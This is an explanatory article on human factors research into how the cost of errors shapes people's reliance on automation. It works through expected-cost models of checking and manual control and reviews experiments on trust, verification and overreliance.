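# How the cost of errors affects reliance on automation

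## What reliance on automation is and what makes an error costly

Automation is a machine or program that carries out a task, or part of one, that a person could do. Examples include autopilots, railway signalling computers, medical decision aids and cars that steer themselves. For several decades, psychologists and engineers have studied when people let such systems act and when they step in. Some of this research examines the cost of error, meaning what a person loses, in money, points, injury or blame, when a wrong action or decision goes through. The stakes of a decision are the size of its consequences, so higher stakes here mean a higher cost of error.

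A driver is on a motorway in a car that can hold its lane and its distance from the vehicle ahead. Heavy rain begins, and she has to decide whether to leave the system on. If she switches it off and steers, she has chosen manual control, which means doing the task without the automation acting for her. If she lets the car carry on, she relies on it. Reliance means letting the automation's action or advice stand instead of doing the task oneself. If she had decided before setting out that the car would do all the motorway driving, that would have been delegation, which is handing over a whole task in advance. She can also keep the system on and compare its steering with the lane markings she can see. This is a form of verification, which means checking the automation's output against other information before accepting it.

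In real work, reliance on automation is usually a matter of degree, although most experiments measure it as on or off. In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) observed experienced British rail signallers who work with Automated Route Setting, a program that sets the routes of timetabled trains. Signallers rarely turn the program off altogether, and then mostly in extreme disruption. Far more often, they disable it over one stretch of track or set a route themselves before the program does.

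### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the most widely used definition of trust in this field, which is the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is open to harm. Reliance is a behaviour, and the paper links trust to it through a sequence borrowed from social psychology. Beliefs about the system shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to an act if circumstances allow.

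A driver's trust in her car's automated system does not always determine whether she relies on it. She may trust it fully but still steer by hand because the rain started suddenly and she had no time to engage it. She may also distrust it but leave it on because she is tired and the glare on the wet road makes her own driving worse.

*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both people's trust in a system and their reliance on it, and found that the average correlation across people was "quite low". Reliance can also persist after a system fails, as in Victor Riley's experiments of the 1990s, which MITRE (2021) recounts. Undergraduates sorted characters into letters and numbers while also correcting the random drift of a marker on a screen. They could hand the sorting to an automated system that was right in either 50 or 90 per cent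 of cases. Only 35 per cent used it under normal conditions and 50 per cent under high workload, and the share did not fall after the system failed. When Riley repeated the work with pilots, a third of them kept the automation on throughout its failure.

If people report on a questionnaire that they trust automation less in a dangerous situation, that is weak evidence that they would switch it off.

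### Likelihood, severity and belief

*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) treats trust as relevant only when people are uncertain how a system will perform and its performance carries some risk. Risk usually means the probability of a harm combined with its severity, but people act on what they believe the probability and severity to be.

In the driver's case, the likelihood of an error, its severity and her belief about its severity can vary separately. The likelihood depends on how often the system misreads the lane in the wet. The severity depends on the car's speed and what is in the next lane. A drift of half a metre may do no harm on an empty road but may kill her if she is beside a lorry. Her belief about the severity may match neither the likelihood nor the actual severity if she has just passed a wreck or has never seen one.

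Rain changes all of these at once. Lee and See list weather among the conditions that can degrade automation and make reliance inappropriate. Rain also reduces how far the driver can see and lengthens her braking distance. Her decision to take the wheel in a downpour is therefore little evidence of how the cost of error affects reliance, since she may think the automation has become less reliable, meaning that it is correct in a smaller share of cases. To isolate the effect of cost, an experiment has to hold reliability fixed, change only the cost of a mistake, and make sure that participants noticed the change.

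Research on trust has often treated risk loosely. Stuck, Tomlinson and Walker (2022) reviewed its foundational theories and concluded that the role of risk "has not been clearly explained". They separate perceived situational risk, the danger a person sees in the circumstances, from perceived relational risk, the danger a person sees in depending on a particular partner. In the few studies available, situational risk affected what people did with the automation, while relational risk had a strong negative relationship with trust. They distinguish both from risk-taking propensity, a person's lasting tendency to accept or avoid gambles. Separating situational from relational risk is useful because a driver who fears the storm and a driver who fears the software would both report high risk, but only the second driver's fear is by itself a reason to drive manually.

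### Missed dangers, false alarms and the cost of checking

Errors also differ in kind, and a single figure for "the cost of error" doesn't show the difference. A car misses a danger if it fails to brake for a stationary vehicle, and raises a false alarm if it brakes hard for spray from the road. The miss may be fatal, whereas the false alarm usually just jolts and annoys the people in the car and perhaps frightens the driver behind.

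When a miss is far more costly than a false alarm, a designer has good reason to make the detector respond to weak evidence. This increases false alarms, especially where the danger is rare. Suppose a hazard is present on one occasion in 1,000, and the detector catches 99 per cent of hazards but fires wrongly on 1 per cent of harmless occasions. Over 100,000 occasions, it gives 99 true alarms and 999 false ones. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) identified false alarms as a common cause of people neglecting automation, and attributed the problem to designers who ignore how rare the dangerous condition is. A high cost of error can thus lower reliance through the machine's design, even if the user never considers the stakes.

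Misses also make people less likely to accept an alarm's silence, while false alarms make them less likely to act when it sounds. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, follows a narrower usage that calls the first behaviour "reliance" and the second "compliance". Lee and See mostly use "reliance" in a broader sense that covers both.

People also have to weigh the cost of an error against the time, effort or money that checking for it takes. Checking the car's speed takes only a glance at the speedometer. To catch a steering error at 120 kilometres an hour, though, the driver has to watch the road constantly, which uses up most of the effort the automation was saving her. The difficulty of checking also depends on the type of automation. Lee and See point out that a person can compare a system that highlights possible targets with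 the raw picture whether or not she relies on it, but she can observe a system that carries out actions, such as an automatic pump controller, only while it is in control. The driver's car is a system of the second type, so she can find out how well it drives in the rain only by letting it do so.

Checking automation is harder still when people have other duties. In flight-simulation experiments from 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found that people monitored an automated task poorly when they also had two tasks to perform by hand, but not when monitoring was their only task. Lee and See mention Neville Moray's view that sparse monitoring can be the best policy, rather than complacency, if it balances the effort of looking against the probability of a failure. The consequences of a failure surely belong in that balance too, and if so, people should monitor more when the stakes are higher.

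### Overreliance and underreliance

Overreliance means accepting the automation's output when it is wrong. Underreliance means rejecting the output, or not using the automation, when it is right. Parasuraman and Riley called these misuse and disuse, and much of the literature still does. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to intervene while a faulty automated navigation system let the ship drift off course for 24 hours and run aground. They illustrate disuse with paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit.

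The same aid can produce either fault. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, describes experiments in which students viewed about 200 photographs of terrain for three quarters of a second each and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was there. An automated "contrast detector" also indicated whether a soldier was present. When students saw the detector's result before they answered, their probability of error was 0.27 when the detector was wrong and 0.13 when it was right, so misuse was the more common fault. This held whether the detector was accurate 60, 75 or 90 per cent of the time.

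In other experiments the students gave their own answer first and saw the detector's verdict afterwards. At the end they chose whether their own answers or the detector's would determine their pay, which was 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer in ten randomly drawn trials. Even among students who had learned that the detector had done far better than they had, 81 per cent chose their own answers. The two set-ups differ in more than order, since the later choice was about whose overall record to use rather than how to judge a single photograph. Still, a result about "reliance" from one set-up does not carry over to the other.

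If overreliance is counted case by case, someone who always follows an aid that is right nine times in ten will be recorded as overrelying each time the aid errs, even though always following it may be the best policy open to her. Dzindolet and colleagues judge the policy instead, defining disuse as the failure to rely on an aid when relying would maximise gains or minimise losses. This standard requires a comparison of expected costs, so nobody can call a choice misuse or disuse without knowing what the errors cost. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) also lists among the causes operators who never weigh the options because they do not recognise that they have both an automated and a manual one.

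### Trust against self-confidence

The standard account of why people switch between manual and automatic control comes from experiments that John Lee and Neville Moray published in 1992 and 1994. Their participants ran a simulated orange-juice pasteurisation plant for two hours a day over three days. They could run each of the plant's three subsystems by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. One subsystem failed occasionally. Participants rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control.

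Trust alone did not explain whether participants used the automation. People tend to use automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in themselves, and to take manual control when it does not. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, fitted a time-series model with ratings of trust and self-confidence and a fixed bias for each person. The model accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variance in the use of the three controllers. Part of that fit reflects habit, since participants seldom switched between automatic and manual control within a session, even after a fault. Patton later found that higher trust and lower self-confidence also went with more use of automation in a warehouse task and in a task of detecting hostile ships.

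The account explains the driver's behavior in the rain rather well. Suppose her trust in the car is 7 out of 10 and her confidence in her own driving is 8, so she steers. The downpour lowers her trust to 6 and her self-confidence to 5, so she now leaves the system on even though she trusts it less than before.

But the account has no separate term for the cost of an error. If the driver's two ratings stay the same, the prediction is the same on an empty road at 30 kilometres an hour as beside a lorry at 120. Cost can affect the prediction only by changing one rating relative to the other, for instance if danger makes her doubt the car more than it makes her doubt herself.

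Broader frameworks include the cost of errors but do not settle whether it increases or decreases reliance. Parasuraman and Riley list risk, trust and workload among the influences on use, and warn that interactions and large individual differences make prediction difficult. Lee and See add perceived risk to the attitudes that form an intention to rely. Dzindolet and colleagues make two predictions that are hard to reconcile. They expect grave penalties for failure to make people put in more effort and do the task themselves, so that disuse may be the main problem in combat, and they cite interviews with Gulf War soldiers who turned their automated systems off. But they also expect that larger rewards and penalties would have reduced disuse among the students in their experiments, presumably because students with more to lose would have thought harder about which record to bet on. They had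 not varied the consequences in those experiments, so they could not test either prediction.

A driver using automated steering beside a lorry can take the wheel, watch the steering more closely, or leave the car in control because they judge that it drives more safely than they would in that weather. Does a higher cost of error make people more likely to take manual control, check the automation, or rely on it?

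## When a higher cost of error should change who has control

A higher cost of error can favour manual control, checking the automation or letting it run unchecked, depending on how often the person and the automation make errors and how much the person's work costs. The usual benchmark compares the average cost of each option for a risk-neutral person, who regards a certain loss of £1 and a one-in-ten chance of losing £10 as equally bad. People who dislike or enjoy gambles will weigh the options differently.

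Suppose a clerk pays invoices, and a program can read each invoice and fill in the payment for her. Let C be the cost of a wrong payment, a the share of invoices that the program gets wrong, and m the share that the clerk gets wrong by hand. Her manual work on one invoice costs e in time and effort, in the same currency. If she accepts the program's figure without looking, an invoice costs her aC on average. If she does it by hand, it costs mC + e. The program is therefore cheaper when

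(a − m)C < e

If the program errs no more often than the clerk, the left side is zero or negative, and the program is cheaper whatever a wrong payment costs. If it errs less often, a higher cost of error strengthens the case for automation. With error rates of 2 per cent for the program and 5 per cent for the clerk, each £100 increase in the cost of a wrong payment adds £3 per invoice to the program's advantage.

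If the program errs more often than a person, manual control becomes cheaper once the cost of an error, C, exceeds e/(a − m), where e is the cost of manual effort per task, a is the program's error rate and m is the person's. For example, if a program gets 10 per cent of invoices wrong, a clerk gets 5 per cent wrong, and manual work costs £3 an invoice, manual control is cheaper once a wrong payment costs more than £60. Spending £3 on manual work prevents £1 of expected loss when a wrong payment costs £20, and £10 when it costs £200.

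The same holds for the driver in the rain. The danger gives her a reason to take the wheel only if she drives better than the car in that weather, and by enough to justify the effort.

The account that compares trust with self-confidence roughly compares only a with m. It therefore predicts that a clerk who rightly thinks she is more accurate than the automation will take over even the £20 invoices, although she loses money by doing so. Some models do include payoffs. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, describe one based on decision field theory, a psychological account of how preferences build up over time. At each moment, the person's preference for automation loses a fixed fraction of its strength and gains the expected payoff of automation minus that of manual control.

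In such a model, higher stakes may not change the choice immediately. Suppose the preference loses a fifth of its strength at each step and the payoff difference has long been +1, so the preference has settled at 5. The stakes then rise and the difference becomes −1. Ignoring random fluctuations, the preference falls to 3, 1.4 and 0.12 before turning negative at the fourth step. The benchmark switches immediately, so a person who follows the model will switch too late even if all her estimates are correct.

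### The value of checking

The clerk can also let the program fill in the payment and then check it. If a check costs v and catches a share d of the program's errors, and she can correct what she catches for nothing, an invoice costs her v + (1 − d)aC. Checking beats plain acceptance when

d·a·C > v

The left side grows with C, so higher stakes always favour checking the output over accepting it unchecked, as long as the check catches some errors. At high stakes, checking also beats manual control if the rate of errors it misses, (1 − d)a, is lower than the clerk's own error rate.

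Suppose a check costs £1. The clerk catches 80 per cent of the program's errors when she can compare the payment with the original purchase order, and 30 per cent when she can only judge whether the amount looks plausible. The average costs per invoice are as follows.

| Cost of a wrong payment | Accept unchecked | Check, catching 80% | Check, catching 30% | Work by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £10 | £1.00 | £1.20 | £1.70 | £3.50 |
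| £20 | £2.00 | £1.40 | £2.40 | £4.00 |
| £50 | £5.00 | £2.00 | £4.50 | £5.50 |
| £80 | £8.00 | £2.60 | £6.60 | £7.00 |
| £200 | £20.00 | £5.00 | £15.00 | £13.00 |

With the purchase order, checking is the cheapest option whenever a wrong payment costs more than £12.50. Checking leaves 2 per cent of payments wrong, compared with 5 per cent by hand, and takes a third of the effort, so manual control is never cheapest. Without the purchase order, acceptance is cheapest when a wrong payment costs up to about £33, checking from there to £100, and manual control above that.

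In this example, manual control can be the best choice at high stakes only if the check catches fewer than half of the program's errors, because a check that catches half leaves 5 per cent wrong, the same as the clerk. A check that catches fewer than one error in six is not worth making at any stakes, because once the stakes are high enough for it to save more than it costs, working by hand is already cheaper.

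Correcting an error is rarely free. If the clerk has to redo each invoice on which she finds a mistake, at £3 each, the better check is worth paying for only when an error costs more than £15.50, rather than £12.50. A bigger problem is that checkers also "correct" things that were right. Suppose that the clerk, judging by plausibility alone, wrongly changes 2 per cent of the correct payments. The share of wrong payments after her check is then 8.8 per cent instead of 7, and checking is never the cheapest option, whatever the value of C. If she wrongly changes 4 per cent, she introduces more errors than she removes, so her checking does more harm as the cost of an error rises.

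She can also choose how thoroughly to check. If every £1 of checking catches 80 per cent of the errors still left, the best amount to spend is about £1.30 when a wrong payment costs £50, £1.73 when it costs £100 and £2.16 when it costs £200. Each doubling of that cost adds only 43p, because each extra pound of checking catches fewer errors than the last. When a wrong payment costs less than about £6, it is best to spend nothing on checking, which agrees with Neville Moray's view that sparse monitoring can be good policy.

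### When the error rates are uncertain or change

All these results assume that both error rates are known. *Adaptive Automation*, Inagaki's (2003) chapter on systems that shift control between people and computers, quotes the engineer Thomas Sheridan's complaint that the data for comparing people with machines in a given context are "mostly unavailable". They are also expensive to collect. Distinguishing a 10 per cent error rate from a 5 per cent one takes about 430 cases each from the person and the machine, with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false positive and an 80 per cent chance of finding the difference. Distinguishing two errors in 10,000 from one in 10,000 takes some 235,000 cases from each. Designers usually make errors rare where a single one would be disastrous, so evidence for choosing between person and machine is scarcest in those systems.

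The switching point is very sensitive to these error rates when they are close. If the clerk's true error rate is 8 per cent rather than 5, manual control is better than plain acceptance only when an error costs more than £150, instead of £60. If the rate is 11 per cent, manual control is never better than plain acceptance.

A higher cost of error is often a better reason to test the automation than to switch it off. Uncertainty about the error rate doesn't by itself change a risk-neutral choice. If the clerk thinks the program's error rate is equally likely to be 2 or 18 per cent, she should act for now as if it were 10. But leaving checking aside, knowing the true rate would save her an average of £3 an invoice when a wrong payment costs £100, and £4.50 when it costs £200.

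A person's error rate can also change as the danger grows. Inagaki's main example is an engine failure during takeoff. Below a certain speed, V1, the pilot should abort. At or above it, she should take off and then make an emergency landing. She has one or two seconds to notice the alert, interpret it, decide, and start to slow the aircraft. Inagaki's model accounts for false alerts, the pilot's misreadings and hesitation, and the varying harm from wrong or late decisions. Expected loss is lowest when the pilot has authority well below V1. Just before V1, the computer should have authority if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has failed. At speeds in between, who should have authority depends on the situation.

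The pilot may judge an engine better than the computer when she has time, but worse when she has only a second left. A single value of m for the whole takeoff would hide this difference. An "Engine failure" warning means abort before V1 and go after it, so Inagaki also considered helping the pilot by showing "Go" or "Abort" instead. But in experiments Inagaki ran with Takae and Moray, decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than when authority could shift between pilot and computer.

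Effort can change with the stakes too. The clerk may take more care over invoices where a mistake is expensive, as Dzindolet and colleagues expected of people who face grave penalties. Suppose she can cut her error rate from 5 to 2 per cent by spending £6 instead of £3 on an invoice. As in the choice between her and the program, the extra £3 is worth spending if it saves more than it costs, which it does when a wrong payment costs more than £100. An experiment that raises the stakes may therefore change m and e along with C, so a shift towards manual control need not mean that participants have stopped trusting the automation. They may have become better at the task, or willing to work harder at it.

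The cost of a mistake can also depend on who makes it. If the program's wrong payments all go to the same few suppliers, who return the money, they might cost £40 each, while the clerk's scattered mistakes cost £100 each. The program's errors then cost an average of £4 an invoice, while the clerk's cost £5, plus £3 for her effort. The program is cheaper even though it errs twice as often, and if both kinds of mistake became ten times as expensive, the difference would grow from £4 to £13 an invoice. When stakes are high, the better choice is the party with the lower expected loss from errors, even if that party makes more of them.

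### Misses and false alarms

A single error rate is especially misleading in detection tasks. In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) proposed an expected-value method for deciding whether a person or a machine should watch for failures. It uses each one's probabilities of misses and false alarms, the costs of wrong decisions and benefits of right ones, and the prior probability of a failure.

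Consider a chemical plant that has a gas leak on one shift in 100. An automatic detector misses 2 per cent of leaks and raises a false alarm on 10 per cent of safe shifts. A human inspector misses 20 per cent of leaks but raises a false alarm on only 1 per cent of safe shifts. Because leaks are rare, almost all errors are false alarms, and the detector makes about eight times as many errors as the inspector. If p is the probability of a leak, the expected cost of errors for either of them is

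p × (miss rate) × (cost of a miss) + (1 − p) × (false-alarm rate) × (cost of a false alarm)

If we ignore effort, the detector is the better choice when a miss costs more than 49.5 times as much as a false alarm. If a false alarm means an hour's shutdown and a miss means an explosion, the ratio is probably far higher, so the plant should use the detector despite its poor overall record.

"Higher stakes" is therefore ambiguous in tasks of this kind, because it can mean a larger cost of an explosion, which favours the detector, or a larger cost of a shutdown, which favours the inspector. If both costs double, the choice stays the same. The choice also depends on how often leaks occur. If they occur on one shift in 200, the detector is worth using only when a miss costs more than 99.5 times as much as a false alarm.

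The calculation treats each party's error rates as fixed, but false alarms make people less likely to act when an alarm sounds. If the plant's staff came to ignore a third of the detector's alarms, they would fail to respond to about 35 per cent of leaks and would still shut the plant down on nearly 7 per cent of safe shifts. Both rates are worse than the inspector's, so no ratio of costs would justify replacing her. The designer needs the combined error rates of the detector and its users, which may be much worse than the detector's rates on a test bench.

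### Choosing case by case

So far the clerk has treated all invoices with the same cost of error alike. But the program probably makes more mistakes on some invoices than on others. Suppose four fifths of the invoices are clearly printed and the rest are smudged, and the program gets 2 per cent of the clear ones and 42 per cent of the smudged ones wrong. Its overall error rate is still 10 per cent. When a wrong payment costs £100, accepting everything costs £10 an invoice and doing everything by hand costs £8. Accepting the clear invoices and doing the smudged ones by hand costs £3.20 an invoice on average, if the clerk's 5 per cent error rate holds for smudged invoices too.

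Statisticians and engineers have studied this kind of choice since the 1950s by asking when a classifier should decline to answer. Chow (1957) sought the best design for a machine that reads printed characters and can reject a character, leaving it unclassified. He gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. Under the 1970 form of Chow's rule, if an error costs 1 and a rejection costs c, the machine should answer only when its probability of being wrong on that case is below c.

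The rule follows from the clerk's inequality, applied to one invoice at a time. When the program rejects an invoice, the clerk does it by hand at a cost of mC + e. Dividing by C, so that an error costs 1, gives

c = m + e/C

When a wrong payment costs £20, c is 0.20, and the program should fill in the payment only if it is more than 80 per cent likely to be right. As the cost rises, c falls, to 0.10 at £60 and 0.06 at £300, but it always stays above 0.05, the clerk's own error rate. The clerk should therefore handle more invoices when errors cost more, but never one that the program is more likely to get right than she is.

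She may also do worse on smudged invoices. The version of the rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* covers this because its rejection cost can differ from case to case.

In that 2023 paper's notation, c becomes c(x), where x is the individual case. If the clerk gets 20 per cent of smudged invoices wrong and 1.25 per cent of clear ones, her overall error rate is still 5 per cent. When a wrong payment costs £100, splitting the work then costs £6.20 an invoice, which saves less than before but is still cheaper than giving all the invoices to either party.

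Chow's rule can work with inexact probabilities, provided the errors don't put a case on the wrong side of the threshold. In *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the example is a c of 0.2, where it makes no difference whether the probability of being right is 0.88 or 0.96, since both are above 0.8. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) therefore overstates the problem when it objects that the rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. When a wrong payment costs £60, though, a program that reports 95 per cent confidence on invoices it gets right 85 per cent of the time will keep invoices it should pass to the clerk. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities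 contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class.

A similar threshold governs when a program should act unprompted. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), described LookOut, a program that estimated from an open email how likely the user was to want to schedule a meeting. It could then do nothing, ask her, or open her calendar and draft the appointment. Horvitz assigned a value to each of four outcomes, according to whether the program acts and whether the user wants it to. Let B be the benefit of a wanted action over doing nothing, and K the harm of an unwanted one. If p is the probability that the user wants the action, acting is better than doing nothing when p exceeds

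K/(K + B)

The threshold is 0.5 if the harm equals the benefit and 0.9 if the harm is nine times the benefit. Horvitz notes that the threshold rises when the user is deep in other work, because an interruption then does more harm. It falls when she is in a hurry, because failing to help her then does more harm. Serious harm from inaction can therefore justify automated action on weaker evidence, so higher stakes do not always call for more caution.

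Asking the user first adds an option between acting and doing nothing, as checking did for the clerk. Suppose that a wanted action is worth 1, an unwanted action does a harm of 1, and the interruption of being asked does a harm of 0.2, whatever the answer. The program should then ask when p, the probability that the user wants the action, is between 0.2 and 0.8, and act without asking above that. If the harm of an unwanted action rises to 9, the program should ask until p reaches about 0.98. It should still do nothing when p is below 0.2, so the greater harm only changes some cases where the program would have acted without asking.

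### Comparing losses with automation on and off

Using any of these rules requires an estimate of how well the person and the automation perform, and the obvious source is a record of results with the automation on and off. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues propose a measure called relative risk, which is the share of tasks that failed with the automation on divided by the share that failed under manual control. If the ratio is below 1, the automation has the lower risk and the operator may be inclined to engage it, but if it is above 1, she should refrain or be careful. Researchers can update the ratio throughout a trial and use points from a scoring system instead of counts of failures.

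Total scores can mislead, because an operator has more time to lose points in a mode they use for longer. For example, a driver who loses 30 points in 50 minutes with the automation on and 10 points in 10 minutes with it off loses three times as many points under automation, but loses them more slowly, at 0.6 points per minute instead of 1.

Even a correct ratio does not settle who should have control, because the choice depends on effort, the cost of an error and the difference between the error rates, none of which the ratio gives. The clerk's program has a relative risk of 2 whatever the stakes, but accepting its output is cheaper than working by hand only while a wrong payment costs less than £60. If the error rates were 0.2 and 0.1 per cent, the relative risk would still be 2, but accepting the output would be cheaper until a wrong payment cost £3,000.

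A more serious problem is that operators choose when to use the automation. Suppose a driver covers 1,000 easy stretches and 1,000 hard ones. The automation fails on 2 per cent of the easy stretches and 20 per cent of the hard ones. The driver fails on 1 per cent and 10 per cent, so the automation is twice as risky on both. She uses it on 900 of the easy stretches and 100 of the hard ones, and drives the rest herself. The automation then fails 38 times in 1,000 and she fails 91 times in 1,000. The measured relative risk is 0.42, so the automation looks less than half as risky as the driver.

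The bias can also go in the opposite direction. Victor Riley's students used automation more when their workload was high. If a task is also harder at those times, the automation will look worse than it is. Higher stakes may also change the bias if they change which situations people handle themselves. A fair comparison requires both modes to face the same conditions. The surest way to achieve this is for the experimenter, not the operator, to decide at random when the automation is on.

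## Whether people check automated advice more when mistakes cost more

In several experiments, researchers varied the cost of a mistake and recorded whether people accepted or checked advice from a decision aid. In most of these experiments, people checked the advice more when mistakes cost more, but in a recent one, they accepted wrong advice more often.

### Tasks in which a check gives the answer

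Ezer, Fisk and Rogers (2008) asked 16 younger adults (aged 18 to 28) and 16 older adults (65 to 74) to do a counting task with an aid that was sometimes wrong. During the task, they separately varied the cost of an error and the cost of checking the aid. They counted a trial as reliance if the participant agreed with the aid without doing the count themselves.

In a counting task, people check the advice by counting for themselves, and a careful counter catches every error. Counting is therefore better when it loses fewer points than accepting the advice would on average. For example, if an aid is wrong one time in five and the penalty for an error is 10 points, accepting the advice loses an average of 2 points. If counting loses 3 points, it is better not to count. Raising the penalty to 20 points raises the average loss to 4 points, which makes counting better.

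Participants relied on the aid less as the cost of an error rose, as this predicts. But they tended to underrely on it overall, counting by hand when accepting the advice would have had a lower expected cost. Someone who dislikes gambles might do this deliberately, because a count gives a surer result. The students who bet on their own answers in the experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues showed a similar tendency.

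The effect of verification cost is harder to explain. According to the abstract, participants relied on the aid more when verification cost less, even though the lower cost gave them a reason to count for themselves more often. Unless the abstract is misworded, participants were not simply comparing expected costs.

In *Progress Report Summary*, an earlier account of the work, Rogers reported that the age groups did not differ significantly in how much they relied on the automation, but younger adults were more likely to change their reliance as the costs changed. With 16 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a very large overall difference, of about one standard deviation. Ezer, Fisk and Rogers suggested that the older adults may have been less able to keep track of the changing costs, and recommended that designers consider stating the costs explicitly. If they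 are right, some people who seem indifferent to the stakes may not know what the stakes are at that moment.

Hoesterey and Onnasch (2023) used virtual reality to make mistakes feel physically dangerous. Each participant stood in a capsule next to a tall mast and had to walk along a ramp to reset a piece of equipment. The atmosphere could destroy the ramp unless the participant first diagnosed its condition and applied the right protective alloy. If they chose wrongly and did not step back in time, the ramp broke and they fell for a second and a half. The capsule was half a metre above the ground in half the trials and 70 metres up in the rest. Participants rated the walk as riskier at 70 metres.

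An aid gave 34 participants the exact atmospheric condition and the alloy to use. They could accept this diagnosis or check it against instruments, which took two readings if something was wrong with the atmosphere and four if nothing was. For the other 31, the aid only narrowed the possibilities, so they had to read instruments to finish the task.

People who received the full diagnosis took more of the readings needed to confirm it at 70 metres than at half a metre. They checked less as the experiment went on, but much less so at 70 metres. The other group took the same number of readings at both heights, so height did not make everyone check more. Even at 70 metres, people with the full diagnosis checked less than the other group, by 0.69 standard deviations, compared with 0.94 at half a metre.

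Hoesterey and Onnasch regard the reduced checking as inappropriate, because they had told participants to always verify the diagnosis. But the aid was never wrong, and participants could see this because the ramp held each time. Someone who starts with no idea of an aid's error rate can estimate the chance that its next answer is wrong as 1/(n + 2) after n correct answers in a row. After eight correct answers, the estimate is one in ten, so checking is no longer worthwhile if a wrong answer is ten times as bad as having to check. If a wrong answer is 100 times as bad, checking remains worthwhile until the aid has given 98 correct answers, and the experiment had only 32 trials. A sensible person would therefore check less over time, but with a smaller decline when the stakes are higher.

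The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Hoesterey and Onnasch excluded three people who never checked anything at either height, and including them would have reduced the average effect of height. Participants also found the ramp less frightening over time, especially at 70 metres. The researchers suspect that operators who face a danger for a long time will respond to it less. And because the aid made no mistakes, the experiment can't show whether the extra checking would have caught any.

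In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2023), participants chose the best unmanned vehicle for each mission, with advice from an aid that sometimes made mistakes. The researchers used payments to make some decisions riskier than others. Participants could check the advice with a calculator, but lost money each time they did.

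On high-risk missions, participants verified the advice more often and were more likely to reject it when it was wrong. They also reported a higher workload. Their greater use of the calculator suggests that they rejected more wrong advice because they were finding the errors, not just because they were more suspicious of the aid in general. Among these experiments, this is the clearest evidence that higher stakes can lead to useful checking, even when people have to pay for it.

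Loft and colleagues also varied the aid's transparency, meaning how much the display shows about the basis for its advice. With the more transparent display, people used the calculator less and no longer took extra time over high-risk decisions. Their decisions were no more accurate, and their workload did not change. Loft and colleagues count the reduced time and checking as a benefit, which is right as long as the display helps people find errors about as well as the calculator does. If the display only makes the advice look convincing, skipping checks will do the most harm on high-risk missions.

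### Trust ratings and trust in use

Hoesterey and Onnasch's participants checked the aid more at 70 metres, but their trust ratings did not differ between the heights and rose during the experiment in both groups. A researcher who used only questionnaires would have concluded that the danger made no difference.

Sato and colleagues (2020) also found that risk had little effect on trust. They told one group that they would have to repeat the experiment if they performed poorly. This group perceived substantially more risk than the other, but the threat had no overall effect on trust, performance or how people divided their attention. Under high workload, the threatened group trusted the aid slightly more.

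Chancey and colleagues (2017) asked whether trust influences behaviour more when something is at stake. They told one group of participants that poor performance would prolong the session without extra pay, and gave the other group no such warning. They also varied the aid's reliability and whether its mistakes were mainly false alarms or misses. They then used a mediation analysis to test whether the aid's errors changed how readily people acted on its alarms by changing their trust in it.

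Trust played this intermediate role only in the group that faced a longer session. In the group with nothing to lose, trust in the aid did not explain whether people acted on its alarms. Earlier experiments by Bustamante (2009) and by Wiczorek and Manzey (2010), which did not vary the risk, also did not find that trust played this role. Those results fit imperfectly with the idea that trust matters only when people have something to lose, because Wiczorek and Manzey paid participants according to their performance, which gave them something to lose.

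Chancey and colleagues' result is compatible with the unchanged trust ratings in the virtual-reality experiment. Suppose two people rate their trust in an aid at 4 and 8 out of 10. When mistakes have no consequences, both accept nine recommendations in ten because checking is a nuisance. When mistakes have serious consequences, the first person accepts five in ten and the second eight. Their ratings haven't changed, but average reliance has fallen, and the ratings now predict who relies on the aid more. Patton and Wickens may have found such a low average correlation between trust and reliance partly because mistakes have little consequence in many laboratory experiments.

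### A task in which longer thought did not help

In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2026) expected higher stakes to reduce overreliance but found more of it. Participants recruited online diagnosed an invented bone disease from pictures of "Blockies", computer-generated creatures made of eight blocks. A creature had the disease if it showed at least two of the listed symptoms. Participants diagnosed 40 pictures alone, then the same pictures in a different order with advice from an image classifier, which was right on 28 of the 40. After exclusions, 24 people remained in the low-stakes group and 28 in the raised-stakes group.

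Johnson varied the stakes by changing the bonus and the description of the disease. The high-stakes group could earn a bonus of £4.50. Johnson told them that the disease was life-threatening and its treatment invasive, and the screen displayed a warning. The low-stakes group could earn £1.50 and was told that the disease was mild and its treatment low-risk. Everyone received £4.50 in the end.

When advice was available, the raised-stakes group took 0.44 standard deviations longer over each diagnosis but was no more accurate. It also showed more overreliance, an effect Johnson describes as small to medium (r = 0.27). The two groups rated their trust in the classifier similarly.

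The evidence for greater overreliance is fairly weak. With 52 participants, an r of 0.27 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.05, so a few different answers could have made the result non-significant. The groups also differed on only one of three performance measures, overreliance, though Johnson had preregistered the analysis of these measures.

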